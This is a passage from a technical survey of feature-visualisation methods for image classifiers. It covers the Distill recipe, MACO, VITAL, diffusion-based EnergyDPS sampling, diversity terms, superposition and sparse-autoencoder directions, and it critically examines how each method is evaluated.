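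Real networks have many local maxima, so preconditioning can also change which one the ascent reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests the ascent was far from finished. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high frequencies even with every other regulariser switched off. The example suggests it could do both, because an ascent that always stops early never reaches the static.

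### The Distill recipe

Olah and colleagues combined these coordinates with random transformations to make most of the images in their Distill article. The full procedure, with a(y) as the activation of the chosen target, is:

```
z ← random starting values
repeat 2,560 times:
    x ← M z        (rescaled Fourier waves, correlated colours)
    y ← x with 16 pixels of padding on every side
    y ← y shifted at random by up to 16 pixels
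    y ← y scaled by a random choice of
            0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
    y ← y rotated by a random choice of
            -5, -4, -3, -2, -1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees
    y ← y shifted at random by up to 8 pixels
    y ← y with the padding cropped off
    g ← derivative of a(y) with respect to z
    z ← z moved uphill by Adam, learning rate 0.05
show M z
```

The padding prevents artifacts at the edges. The recipe has no smoothness penalty, so it relies on the coordinates and the transformations to suppress static.

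Adam is a common optimiser that divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradient, so on the first step every number in z moves by about the same amount, whatever its weight. In the example, this changes the smooth component by 1 unit and each fine component by 0.05, so fine detail makes up 20% of the energy, as in the example's natural images. If Adam ran directly on the pixels, the first step would move every pixel by the same amount, and *Feature Visualization* shows that this kind of step contains more high frequencies than the plain gradient. The choice of coordinates may therefore matter even more with Adam than with plain ascent.

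Later work often uses only some of these steps. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applied the default transformations from Lucid, the code library released with the Distill article, to VGG networks, but optimised pixels directly and stopped after 100 steps. Flovik combined L2 and total-variation penalties with padding, jitter, scaling and rotation to visualise a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few active directions. The image showed objects with the texture of golf balls.

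### Other networks need other settings

Researchers chose most of these settings by looking at pictures from GoogLeNet, and they often fail on other networks. Baust and colleagues used initial step sizes of 5 for VGG19, 60 for ResNet50 and 5 for DenseNet121. In the second stage, at a slightly larger image scale, they used 2, 20 and 0.05.

The best type of regulariser may also differ between networks. In another test, Baust and colleagues reconstructed photographs from a layer's activations and checked whether a different network could still classify the results. DenseNet121 correctly classified 44.0% of the reconstructions from VGG19 when they used total variation, but only 13.8% when they filtered both the image and the gradient. VGG19 correctly classified 5.9% of the reconstructions from DenseNet121 with total variation and 10.4% with the filters. The layers and the judging networks also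 differed, so architecture alone may not explain the reversal.

This makes it hard to compare networks fairly, since one network's pictures may look worse only because the settings don't suit it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had this problem when they compared nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They found that the best settings sometimes differed even between two units in the same layer, so they replaced two fixed settings with automatic rules.

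The first rule determines when to stop. The program runs for at least 2,500 steps and averages the size of the gradient over a long sliding window. It stops when the average in the latest window is larger than in the window before, which means the gradient has stopped shrinking.

The second rule sets the strength of the diversity term, which pushes several images of the same unit to differ from one another. The program first checks that images made without this term activate the unit more strongly than any photograph in the dataset. It then looks for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. It starts with a weight of 1 and multiplies it by 10 until the activation falls below that threshold, then refines the weight with six steps of binary search. One batch of images took between 2 and 90 minutes on a single graphics card.

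These rules make the images comparable in how strongly they activate their units, but the other parts of the method may still suit some networks better than others. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't revisit every choice.

*Plug-In Inversion* looks for one set of settings that works on every network. It combines jitter and ColorShift with a search that starts from a small patch at low resolution and gradually enlarges it. Ghiasi and colleagues tuned the settings on a ResNet50, used them unchanged on dozens of networks, and tested the resulting images by having other networks classify them. Those networks assigned the intended class to 77.0% of the images made from a vision transformer, compared with 35.2% for an ascent that used L2 and total-variation penalties. For ResMLP, a network with neither convolutions nor attention, the new method did slightly worse, at 49.2%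 against 51.3%. This test may not show whether people would recognise the images.

### Vision transformers

Transformers have been the most difficult models for feature visualisation. In each block of a vision transformer, an attention layer exchanges information between image patches, using lists of numbers called keys, queries and values. A feed-forward layer then processes each patch separately. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied a network that represents each patch with 768 numbers. The feed-forward layer expands these to 3,072 and then compresses them back to 768.

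Visualising keys, queries and values gave mostly high-frequency patterns, but visualising the 3,072 expanded numbers gave readable images. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network packs too many different features into the shorter lists of keys, queries and values, so each number responds to a mixture of features. They didn't test this explanation separately, but they got visualisations from 38 transformer models.

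Ghiasi and colleagues add up one number from each patch and maximise the sum for 400 steps with Adam, using a learning rate that falls from 0.1 to 0. They include a small total-variation penalty. At each step, the network processes eight altered copies of the image, each with a random shift of up to 32 pixels, a ColorShift and random noise. The noise has a standard deviation that starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to 0. They call adding this noise Gaussian smoothing, although it doesn't blur the copies.

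Zimmermann and colleagues objected to the noise and left transformers out of their tests of synthesised images. They argued that adding so much noise amounts to a random search for activating images, and they found that the pictures became unintelligible when they removed or reduced it. "Random search" seems too strong, because in the published formulas the noise is added only to the copies that the network processes. The image itself is still updated along a gradient, roughly that of the activation averaged over noisy copies. But if the pictures are readable only with a lot of noise, it is reasonable to ask how much of their appearance comes from the noise.

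Ghiasi and colleagues provide a partial check by pairing each picture with the photographs that most activate the same unit. One picture looked like gravel, and the photograph that activated its unit most showed a lizard on a gravel road. The unit responded to the patches with gravel and not to those with the lizard, which supports interpreting the picture as gravel, even if the noise affected its style.

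### Mistaking the regulariser for the network

Olah and colleagues' warning about strong priors also applies to these methods, though less strongly, because a viewer may mistake an effect of the regulariser for a property of the unit. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation". The unregularised image means nothing to a person, so the researcher re-expresses it in terms of natural images before anyone interprets it.

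In the king crab pictures, for example, the choice of filter determined whether people appeared in the background. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) restricts part of its optimisation to the middle of the image, which often produces a single centred object and far fewer repeated fragments. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the unit responds most strongly to single, centred objects.

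The main reply, as with the arms on the dumbbells, is that the shapes of crabs and people must come from the network. A blur can affect whether large shapes appear, but it contains no information about crabs or people. The risk mostly concerns smoothness, size, position, colour and the number of objects. It is greater for learned image generators, which could generate a whole crab themselves.

One way to check a picture is to make it again with less regularisation. The blog post *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* did something similar for a channel in VGG19. Its code takes only ten steps and uses no blurring, penalties or transformations, though it does divide the gradient by its standard deviation and clip extreme pixel values. The author judged that the result clearly showed the same feature as the picture in OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of visualisations. The agreement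 suggests that the pattern came from the network, although the comparison covers only one channel and was made by eye.

A regulariser can also hide something the network responds to. For example, a second unit could have the same weight on the smooth pattern as the unit in the 101-component example, but no weight on fine detail. After one plain gradient step in the rescaled coordinates, the two units' pictures differ by less than 0.01% of the energy, so a person couldn't tell them apart. The units also behave similarly on natural images. But the adversarial change to the fine detail that cancels the first unit's response has no effect on the second. The first unit's picture therefore shows what drives it on ordinary images, but hides the sensitivity that adversarial training is meant to reduce.

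## Constraints taken from real images

The Distill recipe already uses some statistics of photographs, but only to set how fast each part of the image changes. Later methods use real images to constrain the result more firmly, with anything from a single average spectrum of photographs to a complete generative model trained on them. The more a method takes from real images, the more recognisable its pictures tend to be, and the harder it is to tell which parts of them come from the classifier.

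### Fixing the spectrum and optimising the phase

The Distill method works poorly on many recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to visualise every ImageNet class in a vision transformer. The images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. The researchers hadn't seen this in older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), rules out this excess by construction.

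The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by two numbers. The magnitude r is the wave's strength, and the phase φ determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

φ* = arg max E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ]

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over transformations.

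A row of eight pixels shows why phase carries structure. If one pixel is 1 and the rest are 0, all eight Fourier coefficients have a magnitude of 1. The pixel is bright because all the waves peak there, and the rest are dark because the waves cancel. Moving the bright pixel changes only the phases. Keeping the magnitudes but choosing random phases gives noise, with a typical pixel value of about 0.35. Edges in photographs also depend on waves of many frequencies lining up. Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase, although one paper they cite, from 2004, calls rapid scene categorisation an "amplitude-based process" (amplitude means magnitude).

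MACO runs for 256 steps. At each step, the program builds the image from the fixed magnitudes and current phases, takes random crops that average 25% of the image, resizes them and adds a little noise. It then updates the phases by gradient ascent. It also averages the pixel gradients over the run to make a transparency mask, which hides regions that the ascent barely affected.

In the example with 101 components, fixing the magnitudes leaves only the sign of each component free. The activation is highest when every component has the same sign as its weight, which gives 1.0 + 0.3 × 100 × 0.05 = 2.5. However long the program runs, fine detail has 20% of the energy, as in the example's natural images. But it adds 1.5 to the activation, whereas in natural images it typically adds or subtracts about 0.15. An image can therefore have a natural spectrum and still combine its fine patterns in a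 way that photographs practically never do.

Fel and colleagues made 500 class images from each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. For the ResNetV2 network, these classifiers assigned the intended class to 82–97% of MACO's images, compared with 20–64% for the Distill method. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48–84% and 25–62%. MACO also did better on the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a network's features for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. This gain was smaller. For ResNetV2, MACO scored 313 and the Distill method scored 318.

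Another test measured how much the realism weakens the response. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, MACO's images had an average logit of 5.1 and an FID of 211. Removing the mask, crops and noise raised the logit to 11.7 but worsened the FID to 325. The Distill method with its usual transformations was worse than MACO on both measures, with a logit of 3.2 and an FID of 259, so greater realism doesn't always mean a weaker response.

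Fel and colleagues also ran a forced-choice experiment, in which 174 people predicted which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class unit more. MACO's images improved their predictions, while images from the Distill method made no significant difference compared with seeing no images. The experiment tested only output class units, and a recognisable picture of the class may be all a person needs to predict what activates them.

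### Matching the activations of reference images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises the pixels of a new image until its activations in several layers before the unit are similar to those of reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. The references for a class are random photographs from that class, and the references for an inner unit are the patches of training images that activate it most.

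"Similar" means that each channel's activations have the same distribution over the image. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 0, 3 and 4 at four positions in the new image, and 6, 1, 0 and 0 in the reference. The program sorts both lists and matches them by rank, so 5 should become 6, 4 should become 1, and 3 and 0 should both become 0. The loss is the mean squared difference, (1 + 9 + 9 + 0)/4 = 4.75. With several references, the program first averages their sorted lists.

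At each step, the program adds up these losses over the chosen layers, adds total-variation and L2 penalties, and changes the pixels to reduce the total. An image tiled with dogs' eyes gets a high loss because the eye channel responds at too many positions. The comparison ignores where activations occur in the image, which may be one reason VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. Görgün and colleagues found the same difficulty in every method they tested.

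For inner units, VITAL must also handle irrelevant content in the references. Patches that show birds' beaks may also show grass, and matching their activations directly would reproduce the grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. It computes these scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the target unit and works backwards, dividing the credit for the unit's activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it.

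Without relevance scores, matching brings back the problem that synthesis was meant to solve. VITAL's standard version for classes uses no relevance scores, and its loss doesn't include the class's own logit. So if photographs of dumbbells often include arms, the synthesised picture will tend to include arms too, whether or not they raise the dumbbell logit.

Görgün and colleagues compared class images from ResNet50 by how often ResNet50 itself assigned the intended class, by FID, and by how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, picked the right class name. The methods they tested included MACO, the Distill method and DeepInversion, which uses feature statistics and also optimises the logit.

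| Images | ResNet50 correct | FID | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

VITAL's 99.9% result follows almost directly from its loss. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last convolutional block over all positions and computes the logits from these averages. An image that matches the reference images' distributions in that block also matches their averages, so its logits are about the same as the references' average logits. The FID result has a similar problem, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective.

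The CLIP score is more independent and gives better evidence that the images are recognisable. But for one vision transformer, CLIP classified 68.2% of VITAL's images correctly, compared with 64.8% of the photographs. VITAL's images can hardly be more realistic than photographs, so the score is probably also higher for typical examples with little clutter.

In this comparison, ResNet50 recognised only 29.4% of its own MACO images, although Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised most of the MACO images made from ResNetV2. MACO's low score as a baseline may be partly due to its settings, because Görgün and colleagues made the images at 224 pixels, while Fel and colleagues used 512.

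Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to judge the pictures. Participants rated how well class images fitted a given word and how closely images for inner units resembled the patches that activated those units most. VITAL scored highest on both, but the second task favours it because VITAL tries to reproduce the activations of such patches. In a third task, participants described a class image without seeing the class name, and the researchers measured how similar each description was to the name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. This is the fairest of the three tests because participants had no hint of what they should see. VITAL also did best in a forced-choice experiment similar to the one for MACO.

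### Searching a generator's latent space

Earlier researchers had already made highly realistic visualisations with image generators. A generator G turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. In *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched for the best code z instead of the best pixels:

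z* = arg max [ a(G(z)) − λ|z|² ]

At each step, the program generates a picture, computes the unit's activation and follows the gradient back through the classifier and then the generator, changing only the code. The penalty, whose strength is λ, keeps the code within the range for which the generator makes good pictures. A follow-up, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2017), added a learned prior, which gives each step a second gradient towards more probable images.

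This approach can only produce pictures that the generator can make. Suppose a unit responds to long, thin necks, but the generator has only learned to produce whole ostriches. The search returns a complete ostrich, and a viewer can't tell that the body and legs don't matter to the unit. Fel et al. and Görgün et al. both object to generators for this reason.

Fel and colleagues also left generator methods out of their benchmark, reasoning that a learned prior would inevitably improve the FID by making the images look natural. A better FID is therefore limited evidence for any method, because a stronger prior improves the score even if the images become less informative about the classifier.

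### Sampling from a tilted distribution

Zhou and colleagues also use a strong learned prior, but they work out how the unit and the prior should combine. They look for a probability distribution over images, from which they can draw several examples, whereas the other methods look for one best image at a time.

Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the unit's activation for image x. Zhou and colleagues want a new distribution q with an average activation of at least m that otherwise stays as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

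KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log(q(x)/p(x)) ]

E_q is the average over images drawn from q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The solution is an exponentially tilted version of p:

q_β(x) = p(x) e^{βs(x)} / Z(β), with Z(β) = E_p[e^{βs(x)}]

The tilt multiplies the probability of each image by a factor that grows with its activation, and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, take any other distribution q and compare it with q_β. Taking the logarithm of the formula for q_β and substituting it into the definition of the divergence gives

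KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β E_q[s] + log Z(β)

The left side can't be negative. So if q has an average activation of at least m and β isn't negative,

KL(q‖p) ≥ β E_q[s] − log Z(β) ≥ βm − log Z(β)

If we choose β so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m, then q_β reaches this lower bound, and no other distribution does. A higher target m requires a larger β. If natural images already have an average activation of m or more, β is zero and the solution is p.

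The most probable image under q_β maximises s(x) + (1/β) log p(x), which is the usual formula with −(1/β) log p(x) as the regulariser. But the most probable image can be very different from a typical one. Suppose all 150,528 pixel values were drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on grey with variance 1. The most probable image would be plain grey, yet almost every sample would be about √150,528 ≈ 388 away from it. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw samples instead of searching for the maximum.

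In the example with 101 components, suppose each component varies normally around zero, with a standard deviation equal to its natural size. The tilt then shifts the mean of the smooth component by β and the mean of each fine one by 0.05² × 0.3β = 0.00075β. The shifts have the same proportions as the first preconditioned step in the Fourier basis, but they don't depend on when the program stops. The variation around the means doesn't change, so the samples keep a natural amount of fine detail. But they barely show the unit's sensitivity to that detail, because with β = 1 the shift of 0.00075 is tiny compared with the natural variation of 0.05.

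To draw samples, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Their method, EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling), adds guidance from the unit:

```
x ← random noise
repeat for each denoising step:
    x̂ ← the model's estimate of the clean image behind x
    g ← derivative of s(x̂) with respect to x
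    x ← ordinary denoising step from x
    x ← x + (step size) · β · g
show x
```

In the experiments, the guidance also switches off whenever the activation exceeds a chosen cap. The method samples from q_β only approximately, because exact guidance would require the ratio of the tilted distribution to the natural one at every noise level. That ratio is generally unknown, so the method uses the gradient g instead.

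Like natural exemplars, even perfect samples from q_β would include details that often appear alongside what a unit detects but don't affect its activation. Two images with the same activation get the same factor e^{βs(x)}, so their relative frequency stays the same as in nature. Samples for a bird unit would still show branches about as often as photographs of birds do, so a viewer would need to compare many samples to see that the unit doesn't respond to branches.

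Sampling has the advantage of showing what activates a unit weakly as well as strongly. For one unit, samples with low activation showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. Samples with high activation consistently showed a tennis ball, but the surroundings varied more, so someone who saw only the strongest examples might miss the unit's response to the court.

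### The rating study

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network rather than an ordinary classifier. They visualised 100 randomly chosen features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in one middle layer. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimises a text prompt for a diffusion model, and tuned the methods to reach similar activations.

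For each feature and method, four people and two AI models saw a grid of four images, without the name of the method. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear). The average scores were:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
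| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average score, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The four human raters gave it 2.88 on average, compared with 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. Much of EnergyDPS's lead over MACO comes from the third person's scores, and without them the averages would be 2.65 and 2.35. The paper's main table lists human averages of 2.92 and 1.92, which match the averages for only the first three people.

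The MACO baseline may also differ from the published method. The appendix expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes optimising pixels directly, but does not mention fixed magnitudes.

The choice of unit mattered about as much as the choice of method. When Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 random neurons, GPT-5.4 gave the images an average score of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for the sparse features. The raters judged only how clear the images were, so all these scores measure recognisability.

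### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that uses one whole photograph and no generative model. The search starts from the photograph x₀ and changes its Fourier coefficients to maximise

a(τ(x)) − λ |f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))|

Here f is the list of activations in an earlier layer, and λ sets how closely the new image must match the photograph in that layer. At each step, the program applies 16 random crops with added noise to both images and averages the results.

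The kind of change depends on which layer the penalty compares. If the penalty compares pixels directly, the program adds faint patterns all over the image. If it compares activations in a very late layer, new objects can appear anywhere. If it compares activations in an early or middle layer, the program mostly strengthens details already in the photograph.

Starting from a photograph makes it easier to separate the network's effect from the prior's, because a viewer can compare the result with the original. But optimisation can add features that weren't in the original. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised "school bus", bus-like details appeared, although the original image strongly inhibited that logit. A photograph that already maximises the target hardly changes. The paper therefore recommends adding an attribution map, scaled by comparison with many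 other photographs, that shows only the regions that mattered in the original.

The researchers also compared how the network processes different images by correlating the hidden-layer activations each image produces. Accentuated images of a class were more similar to photographs of that class, on average, than the photographs were to one another, but conventional feature visualisations were not. Part of this result follows from the method, which starts from a photograph and penalises changes in one hidden layer. The rest could come from exaggerating what the photographs of a class have in common, which would raise the correlation with all of them.

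### Separating the network from the prior

One way to judge an evaluation is to imagine a method that ignores the network and returns a good photograph of the class. It would score well on FID, CLIP scores and ratings of clarity, so these measure realism or recognisability and can't be used to determine where a picture's content came from. It would also usually pass a check that the target network recognises the image, because an accurate classifier recognises most photographs. Forced-choice experiments do measure predictive value, but the photograph would probably help people with output classes too. These experiments are more informative for inner units, which have no label that a method could use to decide what to draw.

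In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested the influence of the prior more directly by replacing their diffusion model, which had learned from ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces. One automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. Both remained above MACO's scores of 0.42 and 4.49. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. The small changes show that these scores are nearly useless for detecting such a distortion, since the model trained only on faces still scored higher than MACO on features chosen at random. A better comparison would check whether people describe the same concept with both priors, because content that appears with both is more likely to come from the network.

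In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues added another guidance term that rewarded similarity to a text description of a great white shark. Across four images, the similarity score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed completely, but the unit's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different pictures can therefore activate a unit about equally, and a prior can determine which of them a viewer sees. High activation alone doesn't show that everything in the picture matters to the unit.

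Comparing samples made with and without guidance gives better evidence of the unit's influence, because the prior is the same for both. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the guided samples were from a set of unguided ones. The distance was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 and 64.7 at 16.2, while two unguided sets differed by only 0.3. The unit clearly changed what the diffusion model produced, although some of the difference could still come from things that, in photographs, accompany what activates the unit most.

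The most useful tests would be cases where what the network has learned conflicts with the prior, such as when a classifier relies on a feature that has little to do with the class. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing such a feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum, which would score lower on their own benchmark. Choosing methods by these scores could therefore favour methods that hide a network's mistakes.

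## Readable images that still mislead

The methods so far are mostly designed to make a single picture of a unit look natural. Even a perfectly natural picture can mislead, because it may not be representative of what activates the unit.

### One picture, one facet

ImageNet's "grocery store" class includes photographs of rows of fruit, cashiers, and shopfronts seen from the car park. These look very different, but all of them should raise the same logit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* calls these kinds of image the facets of a unit. Without a constraint to favour one facet, gradient ascent may begin a shopfront in one corner and a pile of oranges in another. The paper suggests this is one reason earlier class images had strange colours and disconnected fragments. Restarting from different noise may not help, since Erhan and colleagues found that most starting points led to the same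 picture.

The paper's solution is to start the ascent from a different image for each facet. For an output class, the steps are:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the penultimate layer for each.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
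3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
5. Run ordinary activation maximisation from each blurry average.

For "bell pepper", the method gave a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", it gave rows of seats indoors and the front of the building by day and by night. The method also works for inner units, if the clusters come from the 1,000 of 50,000 validation images that activate the unit most. In the first two convolutional layers, the facets hardly differed. From the third layer up, they differed in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object.

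The network's top label for one of the grocery store pictures was "custard apple", and for another it was "fig". It ranked "grocery store" second for both. According to the paper, this suggests that the method finds real facets, because many training photographs of grocery stores also show little except fruit.

However, the averaged photographs bring back one problem with natural exemplars, because a background shared by most of a cluster may stay in the picture whether or not it affects the unit. The researcher also chooses the number of facets. If that number is ten, the clustering step returns ten groups even if the class has three kinds of image, or thirty.

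### Forcing pictures to differ

*Feature Visualization* gets several facets without using photographs, by adding the diversity term mentioned earlier. To measure how much the images of a unit differ, the program computes a Gram matrix for each image, which records how strongly each pair of channels c and c′ in a layer is active at the same positions:

G(c, c′) = Σ h(i, j, c) · h(i, j, c′), over all positions i, j

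It then writes each matrix as one long list of numbers, vec(G), and compares every pair of images a and b by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / ( |vec(G_a)| |vec(G_b)| )

The program maximises the unit's activation plus a multiple of C, so similar images lower the total.

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. In image A, the first channel has activations of 1, 0, 1, 0 and the second has 0, 1, 0, 1. The two are never active together, so the Gram matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In image B, both channels have activations of 1, 0, 1, 0, so all four entries of the Gram matrix are 2. The cosine between the two matrices is 8/(√8 × √16), or about 0.71. Shifting everything in image A by one position leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so the cosine between the original and shifted versions is 1. The reward therefore favours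 new combinations of features over rearrangements of the same picture.

For the dog-fur unit described earlier, the diversity term produced pictures without eyes and one with edges curving upwards, while the original had only downward curves. For a unit in a higher layer, it produced pictures of several types of ball.

Olah and colleagues warn that the diversity term, which pushes a unit's images to differ from one another, can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. The term can separate facets unnaturally too, so that the images don't divide neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls as a person might want.

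A missing detail is therefore better evidence than an extra one. If a picture without eyes activates the unit strongly, the unit doesn't need eyes to respond, but eyes in one of several diverse pictures may be there only because they make it different from the rest. Even the first inference fails if the diversity term has weakened the activation too much, which is a good reason to limit that term's weight, as Zimmermann and colleagues do.

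### Units that respond to unrelated things

The facets of the ball unit share a common subject, but those of some other units do not. When Olah and colleagues applied the diversity term to unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, they got cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds strongly to several unrelated things. Someone who had seen only a clear picture of a cat would have no reason to expect the unit to respond to cars.

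The usual explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features (properties of the image) than a layer has units, so several features have to share each unit. The AI company Anthropic distinguishes this from composition, which also spreads information over several units. In a composed code for coloured shapes, for example, one unit could represent red and another circles. A red circle would activate both, but each unit would still have one meaning. In superposition, we can't tell what a unit's activation means without looking at other units.

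Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features, and its activations can be negative:

| Feature in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Car body | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Coral reef | −1.0 | 0 |

Unit 1 is polysemantic, because a cat and a car both give it an activation of 0.8. But the weighted sum 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 is 1.0 for a cat, 0.28 for a car and −0.8 for a reef. If a later layer subtracts 0.3 and sets negative results to zero, only the cat gives a positive result. Other weighted sums pick out the car and the reef in the same way, so two units can represent three features.

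This works only if the features rarely occur together. For a cat in front of a coral reef, the contributions of the two features sum to −0.2 in one unit and 0.6 in the other, and the weighted sum is only 0.20. The subtraction leaves nothing, so the layer fails to detect the cat. Cats and coral reefs rarely appear in the same photograph, so the network would lose little by using such a code.

### Directions as targets

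The weighted sum in the example is a direction in activation space, and gradient ascent can maximise it as easily as a single unit. Maximising unit 1 alone doesn't favour a cat over a car, so the resulting image may show either or a mixture. The weighted sum is 1.0 for a cat and only 0.28 for a car, so maximising it favours the cat.

The difficulty is finding the right directions. A clear picture isn't enough to identify one, because random directions in GoogLeNet also often gave interpretable pictures. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions by learning to compress and rebuild the activations of a layer. Write h for the layer's activations and z for the longer list of numbers that the autoencoder computes from them. A common version uses

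z = max(0, Wh + b)

and chooses W, b and a second matrix D to minimise

|h − Dz|² + λ Σ |z_k|

The first term is small if D can rebuild the layer's activations from z. The second keeps most of the numbers in z at or near zero, so that a few directions account for each image. To visualise direction k, the program maximises z_k and passes the gradient back through the autoencoder and then through the classifier.

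The ascent stays the same, but the researcher now has to find the directions as well as visualise them. The directions depend on the autoencoder's training photographs, the length of z, and the penalty weight λ. A poor direction could produce a misleading picture even if the ascent works perfectly.

Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder (a version without the step that sets negative numbers to zero) on the last pooled layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies images from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. One direction it found responds to both churches and petrol pumps. The photographs that activated this direction most all contained tower-like shapes, although the class names alone suggest that it is polysemantic. Whether a unit or direction counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on whether a person notices what the images share.

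Flovik also edited the classifier's final weights to reduce the influence of the tower direction. Accuracy on petrol pumps fell, while accuracy on churches hardly changed. Flovik suggests that the classifier can still recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which may mean that the tower direction normally counts against that class. A visualisation of the direction couldn't have revealed these effects, because it shows what activates the direction and not how the classifier uses it.

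### Neurons and dictionary directions compared

Zhou and colleagues' pictures of sparse features were rated clearer than their pictures of neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested a similar difference by asking people to make choices, mostly using photographs.

The researchers took 80 neurons from 43 layers of a ResNet50. For each neuron, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the whole layer's activations. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations for each photograph as a weighted sum of a few shared directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or weights. From each set of directions, called a dictionary, they kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

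Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or direction, nine that activated it weakly, and two new photographs. They had to choose which new photograph belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Correct for neurons | Correct for directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
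| Photographs with more similar subjects on both sides | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs combined with feature visualisations | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment tried to remove a shortcut. If all the weakly activating photographs show monkeys, a participant can correctly choose the new photograph without a monkey, without knowing what the neuron responds to. The researchers looked for weakly activating photographs whose ImageNet labels matched those of the strong ones, using broader categories when there was no exact match. The error rate was 23.8% for neurons and 14.9% for directions. In the last block of layers, accuracy for neurons was much lower than in the first experiment, which suggests that the shortcut had helped there. But the overall change between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers think they only partly removed the shortcut.

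In all three experiments, the advantage of the directions grew with layer depth. A direction could be easy to recognise and still be irrelevant to the classifier's answer, so the researchers also set each neuron or direction to zero and measured how far the logit fell. Removing a direction had the larger effect in every block except the first.

Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from how the researchers chose the directions. The factorisation groups photographs with similar activations, and keeping one direction per neuron discards whatever else activated that neuron. Nine photographs chosen this way should therefore look more alike than nine chosen by the neuron's own activation. A better basis should have this effect, but the test doesn't show how many directions a person would need to learn to replace the neuron entirely. The researchers also acknowledge that they measure how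 coherent a set of images is, which is only a rough proxy for understanding.

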